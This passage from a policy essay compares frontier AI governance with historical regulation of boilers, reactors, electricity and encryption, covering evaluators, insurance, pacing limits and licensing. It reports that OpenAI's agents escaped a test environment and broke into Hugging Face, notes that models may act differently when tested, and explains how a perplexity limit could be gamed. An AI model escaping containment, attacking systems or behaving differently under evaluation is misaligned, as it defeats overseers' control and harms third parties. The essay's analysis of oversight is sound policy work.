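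METR had negotiated some protection. It could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material, and it could freely publish its main conclusions. These terms were better than the Atomic Energy Commission's treatment of its safety advisers over the Fermi reactor. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement because they can't check most of the reasoning.

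In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk staff. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track a few measures, including how much of Anthropic's research is done by AI and how the company divides its compute. The evaluators would resemble the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, except that Anthropic could remove them.

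A law could remove that weakness by having the inspector report confidentially to a public authority, so that competitors would not see the evidence. California's legislature has passed two bills that would help build the profession. SB 813 would set up a process to recognise independent organisations that can assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet independence rules. Lehane (2026) announced OpenAI's support for both bills in September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, though he would prefer a federal requirement.

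Insurers, rather than government, could probably enforce safety measures on businesses that use AI, as they did for factory boilers. For example, they could refuse to cover a clinic that had no way to stop its booking agent. Small firms need insurance more than large ones, so the pressure would fall mainly on small firms.

Frontier risks are much harder to insure. Insurers set prices from past claims, and nobody has a useful record of claims for an AI system that escapes control or helps someone make a biological weapon. The possible losses are also huge, and insurers backed away from smaller ones with steamboats and reactors. An insurer would also need the kind of evidence that Anthropic wouldn't let METR publish, though the insurer could receive it privately.

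Legislators could still make insurance useful by requiring developers to carry a limited amount of it. An insurer with, say, $1 billion at stake would have a reason to send good inspectors, even if a catastrophe would cost far more. But as with reactors, a government promise to pay the rest would weaken that reason.

### Agreeing in advance where to stop

In 1969, the North Thames gas board stopped converting homes because it was counting too many faults. The leading AI companies have begun to propose a similar pause, in which they would stop at a measurable limit until they had better safety methods.

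In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that the whole industry use a measure called perplexity to limit AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Researchers run a passage through the model, take the geometric average of the probabilities it gave to each word that actually came next, and divide one by the result. If a model gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the average is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so the limit would be a minimum perplexity that no developer goes below until researchers can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

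Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, adopted the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI can exceed human ability, which would loosen as safety methods improve, and they want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or describe a penalty for breaking the rules.

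Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its AI agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, at a "real competitive cost". Unlike a gas board, an AI company that pauses alone can lose customers to its rivals, which is the best argument for a shared limit.

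Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing its own figures and offering to work on shared measures. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, considers perplexity an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Researchers measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards good answers, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. It is also easy to manipulate, and limiting the earlier stage would push developers to do more reinforcement learning.

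*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of manipulation. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it has infinite perplexity on ordinary text because it gives zero probability to a letter that occurs there. Anyone would notice that trick, but a subtler one might work. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 5 on ordinary text, and its developer leaves one unusual kind of text out of the training data. If that kind makes up 5% of the test and the model's perplexity on it is 100, its overall perplexity rises to about 5.8. The model then looks weaker than it is, though it has lost almost nothing its customers want.

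An auditor could catch much of this by reading the training code and data, or by briefly retraining the model to see what abilities come back. Some cases would still be unclear, according to the analysis, which was written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One example would be a company that trained its model to predict several words at once instead of one.

Another difficulty is that researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit was in force. If the limit was lifted or a company broke it, a company could use those methods to catch up quickly to where it would have been without the limit. Someone could also steal the methods in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, partly because a delay is useful even if some of the gain disappears later. They would add limits on research into new training methods and a reasonable outside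 judge.

Limits on compute would be an alternative to perplexity. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute between customers, safety work and capability research, with an independent auditor checking the figures. In their example, a company cuts capability research from 64% of its compute to 19%. They roughly estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay runaway AI self-improvement by a year. An auditor can measure compute more easily than capabilities, but would still have to decide which experiments count as safety research, and much work advances both safety and capabilities.

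Anthropic has also adopted a simpler rule for itself. According to Parekh (2026), a newsletter writer citing Reuters, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's three unreleased models came one to two months apart, so a 14-day wait would fit between them, but a 90-day wait would be longer than any of the gaps and would probably force the company to change its plans.

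None of these limits has a legal basis yet. Competitors who agree to hold back their products might also face antitrust questions, which Congress could settle by writing the limits into a statute. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody has explained how "pacing" would work, and warns that politicians will adopt a flawed version if something frightening happens before anyone does. Proposals since then have partly answered that complaint, but they cover what to measure in more detail than who could stop a company that exceeded the limit.

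### Licences and hazard levels

A licensing authority could block the release of a frontier AI model by refusing a licence. The United States does not require a licence to release AI models, and China's registration system covers only public AI services.

The most drastic American bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Congress has not passed it, and Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Under either ban, a developer couldn't win approval by showing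 good safeguards, as an applicant for a reactor licence can.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal that the Washington Sun put online, borrows more from nuclear regulation. The government would rank models by hazard level, with stronger safeguards at each higher level. The proposal cites as precedents the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale together within six months, and it would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

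The second part of the framework would put independent examiners inside the companies. The idea comes from bank supervision and nuclear plants, and is similar to the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in weapons factories to watch the work. The third part would impose consequences on companies that hide known risks. According to the framework, protections written for makers of ordinary military equipment can shield an AI company when its model fails, even if the company should have foreseen the problem.

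The examiners are probably the most practical part. There are only a few leading companies, and even a large team at each would cost the government little. Unlike METR and the embedded evaluators, public examiners with a legal right to be there would not need a company's invitation. The difficulty would be finding enough examiners.

The scale is more doubtful. The Energy Department can sort nuclear facilities largely by how much dangerous material they hold, which an inspector can weigh, but a model has no comparable quantity. Training compute may already miss several of the strongest models, perplexity ignores half of the training, and the results of hacking tests depend on how hard the testers try. Six months seems short for a scale that would decide which safeguards a company must pay for, although a rough scale might still be more useful than twelve company policies with different thresholds.

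Legislators would also have to decide when a company needs permission. Nuclear licensing began before construction, but most proposals for AI have focused on public release. That may be too late, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, and companies use their newest models internally for months before selling them. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists gaps in British law, including the lack of controls on training and internal use, of a power to stop a dangerous model, and of a legal right for the government to examine one.

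A British licence could control what companies sell in Britain, but it couldn't stop them training a model in Texas. An American licence could, so the American companies' position matters. Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory safety rules, including outside assessment and incident reporting, for the handful of well-funded developers of the most capable systems. This is a considerable change for an industry that had mostly argued for voluntary rules. But OpenAI also wrote in June that government approval of each release should not become the norm, so it supports mandatory testing more clearly than it supports letting officials block a release.

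### What universal service does for safety

Universal service can spread the benefits of AI more evenly, as South Korea hopes to do with its free chatbots, but it doesn't make the models any safer. American farmers got the same electricity as people in towns, and faulty wiring was equally dangerous to both. A government that gives a weak model to 10 million people also exposes more people to its mistakes.

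Any safety gain has to come from terms attached to the service, and those terms apply only to operators that accept the funding. A free service on monitored computers could draw some people away from unmonitored open-weight models, though skilled attackers would be the least likely to switch. The operator can also correct a fault for everyone at once.

The better case for universal service is cyber defence. Lehane, quoting Brockman, describes a limited "defenders window" in which the strongest models can help people repair their systems before attackers have models just as good. Large organisations with security teams usually get such models first. A small hospital or water company may have the same flawed software and nobody to fix it. Trump's June order tells officials to help organisations like these get security tools.

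A full duty to serve would go further and require a developer that offers its best security model to big banks to offer it to small ones on similar terms. The government would probably have to pay for staff as well, since a small water company can't do much with a list of 200 software flaws if it has no engineer. The rural cooperatives had the same problem until the government sent them engineers along with the loans.

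## Where the comparison with infrastructure fails

The engineers the government sent to farm cooperatives worked on lines that took years to reach the next county and then stayed in place. A developer can release an AI model to most of the world in a day, and anyone can copy an open-weight model for almost nothing. Methods that worked for wires, pipes and boilers may therefore not work for AI, although some of the differences matter less than they seem to.

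### Weeks instead of decades

The share of American farms with electricity took 21 years to rise from 11% to 96%, and British gas boards took ten years to convert 13 million households. ChatGPT opened to the public in late 2022, and more than a billion people now use AI.

New models also arrive every few weeks. When Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, it was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis. That is about 2.4 models during each 30-day review by the American government. Anthropic, which is slower, released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, so a 30-day review would take up about a third of the 84 days between them. If officials took 18 months to review each model, which is the current target for American reactor licences, Google would release about 45 more at its current rate before they finished the first review.

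Government reviews of AI models can overlap, so requiring one would delay each release by 30 days without reducing the number of models a company releases in a year. The government would need enough testers to handle two or three Google models at once. Some releases are also cheaper versions of existing models, which might not be good enough at hacking to need a review.

The speed of AI development makes it harder to learn from mistakes. The North Thames gas board could stop long enough to retrain its fitters. If an AI developer's next model is due in three weeks, the developer will probably have finished most of the training before anyone understands what went wrong with the last one.

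### Is AI really spreading that fast?

In 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, the best-known case for slow change, by Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They separate inventing a method, such as the language model, from building products with it and from getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a hospital won't necessarily reorganise its wards just because a better model is available.

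A later guide in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology warns against confusing the number of people who can use a feature with the number who do. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. The guide also criticises a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, much faster than Instagram or Netflix. The comparison is misleading because social networks are not much use until your friends join, and Netflix launched with few films and a subscription fee. ChatGPT then seems to have taken about a year to go from 100 million to 200 million users.

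They accept that people have less time to adjust to AI than they had to adjust to the internet. In the 1990s, people had years to get used to the internet while computers and connections were still expensive. Now everyone gets a new AI feature at once and has to decide straight away whether to use it.

The share of American businesses that told the Census Bureau they had used AI in the past two weeks rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The share of farms with electricity rose from 15.3% in January 1937 to 26.2% in January 1940. That is about 3.6 percentage points a year for farm electricity and 8 for AI, so AI is spreading roughly twice as fast as rural electricity did at a similar stage. But the comparison overstates AI's relative speed, because a farm needed a power line and wiring to be counted,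 while a business can be counted after using AI very little.

Other evidence for fast adoption:

- Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). October's figure was slightly above that.
- Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share using AI rose from about 30% in February to about 41% in October, as Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated from the same survey.
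- More than half of American businesses paid for an AI product in September, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, explains that this figure comes from companies whose transactions the finance firm Ramp can see, and that any payment for AI during the month counts.
- About 41% of individuals said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work, against 18% of firms, according to Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*.

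Big firms adopt AI first, which explains part of the gap between firms and individuals. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found, using the Census data, that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by number of employees.

Much of this use is shallow. Among firms that had adopted AI, 57% used it in three or fewer parts of the business. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of the firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. American firms gave the Census Bureau similar answers, and 95.7% reported that AI had not changed their number of employees (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*).

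The executives in the four-country survey expect AI to have a larger effect over the next three years, though still a modest one. On average, they predict that it will raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, thinks the full change could take a century, partly because AI has given most people no obvious new product comparable to a car or a washing machine. These surveys suggest that governments still have time to write rules for AI in ordinary workplaces.

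The Census figures will be harder to follow from now on. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened its question from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function. Since 19 October 2026, because of an executive order, it has asked businesses about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, and some may answer differently as a result.

### The argument over the next two years

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect much faster change. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, which as a multiplier is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November.

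They now think AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They estimate a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

This calculation depends heavily on one uncertain estimate. METR would not be surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, which would put AI's own contribution anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.4. Lifland and Kokotajlo's group has also overestimated the pace of progress before. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the pace in their 2025 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

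In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) repeated in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that people and organisations will limit the pace of AI more than its abilities will. They had also asked AI agents to do open-ended research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They think AI is much better at tasks with an easily checked answer than at messy ones. But companies have since released stronger models, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests.

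The two sides agree that the answer depends on whether something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July talk to AI researchers, Narayanan said his framework holds unless that happens. Lifland and colleagues predict that it will. Even then, Narayanan doubts that any single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

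How much slow adoption improves safety depends on the danger. It gives a hospital regulator time to write rules for AI, but it does much less to stop a hacker, who needs access to only one capable model. Nor did it protect Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked while OpenAI was still testing them. That attack is hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it. They expect capable models to stay widely available, so their answer to such risks is resilience, which means strengthening whatever an attacker might target.

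### Companies that can outspend governments

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to about $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to company plans Fortune reported in October. At about $2 billion a day, they would spend the equivalent of the €30 billion planned for Europe's seven AI gigafactories in less than three weeks, and of South Korea's yearly budget for AI for All in about two hours. Not all of the $740 billion is for AI, but most governments can't buy much influence over these companies.

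But governments have controlled industries they didn't pay for. Steamboat owners bought their own boats and Detroit Edison's partners largely paid for their own reactor, but both needed permission to operate. Huge private spending is a good argument against relying on conditional finance but a weak one against licences or inspections.

The spending also ties companies to particular places, because a data centre can't move abroad. Each one needs more electricity than most local grids can easily spare. The International Energy Agency's November outlook, as Asianet Newsable reported it, lists delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment as limits on growth. Governments regulate many grid connections. A company that has spent $100 billion on buildings has a lot to lose if an authority refuses to let it run them.

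There are also few AI companies to watch, which makes inspection easier. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) notes that each wave of computing since the 1970s has spread quickly among users while production stayed concentrated, and expects AI to do the same. But Makrehchi also counts a few companies' control of compute, data and platforms among the biggest risks.

### Copies that nobody can recall

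North Thames could send fitters back to any house with a badly converted cooker, but if a developer published an open-weight model and later found a serious fault, nobody could get the copies back. A model with 688 billion parameters, the size of SK Telecom's A.X K2, takes up about 700 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. That fits on one ordinary drive and takes about an hour and a half to transfer over a one-gigabit connection.

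Vermeer found the same weakness in controls on nuclear knowledge. A leaked secret could not be made secret again, and a determined country could rediscover one that had not leaked. Governments had more success controlling things they could monitor, such as uranium, weapons tests and missiles. The American government also tried and failed to stop the spread of open-source encryption, and free-speech law made it doubtful that officials could restrict the distribution of information at all. Vermeer expects similar trouble controlling open-source AI.

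However, a model needs chips to run. Serving millions of people takes a data centre, and training a better model takes a much bigger one. This is why the November rule on data centres abroad focuses on large amounts of compute.

Chip controls can slow down a rival company or army, but they won't stop a small group, such as a criminal gang, from renting the one server it needs. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them can hold the 688-billion-parameter model and falls far below the November rule's limit.

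A developer can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but has to finish every check on an open-weight model before publishing it.

### Hazards without a pressure gauge

Steamboat inspectors could test a boiler with water pressure. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a model would give too much help to someone making a weapon, partly because experts haven't agreed how much is too much. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, which a boiler can't do.

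In 2024 Vermeer thought that descriptions of AI catastrophes were less detailed and rigorous than those of nuclear war, and that such vague risks were unlikely to bring governments together. People knew what nuclear weapons did because of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Evidence about AI hacking has become much more specific since then. OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, and testers can count the software flaws that a model finds. But the case that AI could escape human control still rests mostly on argument.

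But boilers didn't have a good test at first either. Engineers had mistaken ideas about explosions until the Franklin Institute's experiments, and nuclear regulators at first relied largely on expert judgement. Not knowing how to measure a hazard is a good reason to fund research, and regulators can still act in the meantime.

AI researchers have a harder job in one way, because the models change while they study them. Iron stayed the same while the Institute's committee studied it, so the committee's results were still useful in 1852. A test designed around this year's models may miss what next year's models can do.

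### Rival states and foreign models

Bryson argues in *Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?* that the only really new thing about today's big technology companies is their reach across borders. Electricity, railways and telephones could also have crossed borders, but governments saw them as essential to national security and kept them national. Britain could therefore set a 50 hertz standard for its electricity supply without asking anyone else, while the European Union has to regulate AI models that companies train in California and China.

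A country that restricts its own AI companies may also just send customers to foreign developers such as China's Moonshot AI. American encryption firms seem to have lost sales in a similar way. Vermeer advises avoiding policies that pit national security against economic strength, and he thinks international competition might be the greatest source of risk from AI.

Rivalry didn't make control of nuclear weapons impossible, though. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Dozens have become capable of building or acquiring them, but only ten have done so, and South Africa later gave its weapons up. Countries that renounced nuclear weapons could still get civilian nuclear technology. Vermeer suggests that an international body for AI could make a similar offer, so that countries could share in the benefits without each building its own frontier developer.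 However, sharing civilian nuclear technology probably also sped up the spread of weapons.

The United States still has an advantage in computing capacity that it can bargain with. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. That advantage will shrink if Chinese companies learn to make better chips in large numbers.

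Bryson proposes treaties that needn't include every country. Governments could join or leave, no single government could veto a decision, and companies that followed the rules would get better terms. Decisions might need the agreement of governments representing 70% of the population covered. Bryson admits the plan is ambitious. Its weakness is that the United States and China, whose companies make nearly all of the strongest models, could both stay out.

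### Choosing the comparison

People often choose the historical comparison that suits the policy they already want. Sam Altman has suggested an atomic energy agency for AI, which implies international inspection. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity, which favors patience and adaptation. Supporters of open models point to the internet, where openness and transparency worked well.

The same case can support opposite conclusions. Someone who wants AI regulation can point out that steamboat explosions fell sharply after 1852, and an opponent can reply that they had been falling for years. The available cases are also skewed, because historians write about the dangers that came true. We rarely hear about a technology that frightened people, went unregulated and turned out to be harmless.

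Vermeer at least explains how he chose his cases. He picked nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering because influential people were already proposing to copy their rules for AI, and because the four differ a good deal from one another. This tests the popular comparisons, but he notes that others, such as self-driving cars, might also fit. His comparison comes down to four features:

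| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard for newcomers to compete | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical things that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Some of these answers depend on the period. The internet had no obvious safety risks when engineers designed it, and the genetic engineering column describes the 1970s.

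Genetic engineering is the only one of the four cases in which researchers paused their own work. In the early 1970s scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Some feared they might create a microbe that caused cancer and called for a pause on certain experiments, which researchers around the world observed. In 1975 about 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules that let the work restart.

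Scientists' later call for a pause on editing the genes of human embryos failed. In 2018 a Chinese researcher announced the birth of gene-edited babies, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. By then more people had a stake in the research, more money was involved, and the argument was about ethics as well as safety.

Vermeer concludes from this that a pause on AI is unlikely to work unless people first agree on the risks. A 2023 open letter asked for a pause, and even many of its signatories ignored it. The leading American companies have since begun to discuss shared limits, which brings them closer to the Asilomar scientists of the 1970s, but they still disagree about what to measure and have far more money at stake than the scientists did.

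Vermeer's choice among the four depends on what AI turns out to be like. If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor, he thinks nuclear controls are a useful model. If it poses little risk, governments could mostly leave it to private bodies, as they did with the internet. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, he suggests partnerships between government, companies and scientists, like those for genetic engineering, and warns that aggressive controls could fail as they did with encryption.

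In 2026, AI fits more than one of these descriptions. A closed frontier model matches the nuclear column in all four rows, because training it takes a huge number of chips. An open-weight model that anyone can run on a rented server looks much more like encryption. A single set of rules for AI would probably suit one of them badly.

Vermeer writes that AI is like all of these examples and none of them, and he quotes another researcher's warning that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half". The right comparison can also change. Nuclear-style controls on AI depend on specialised chips, and Vermeer points out that these controls may stop working if people learn to build dangerous models on ordinary computers.
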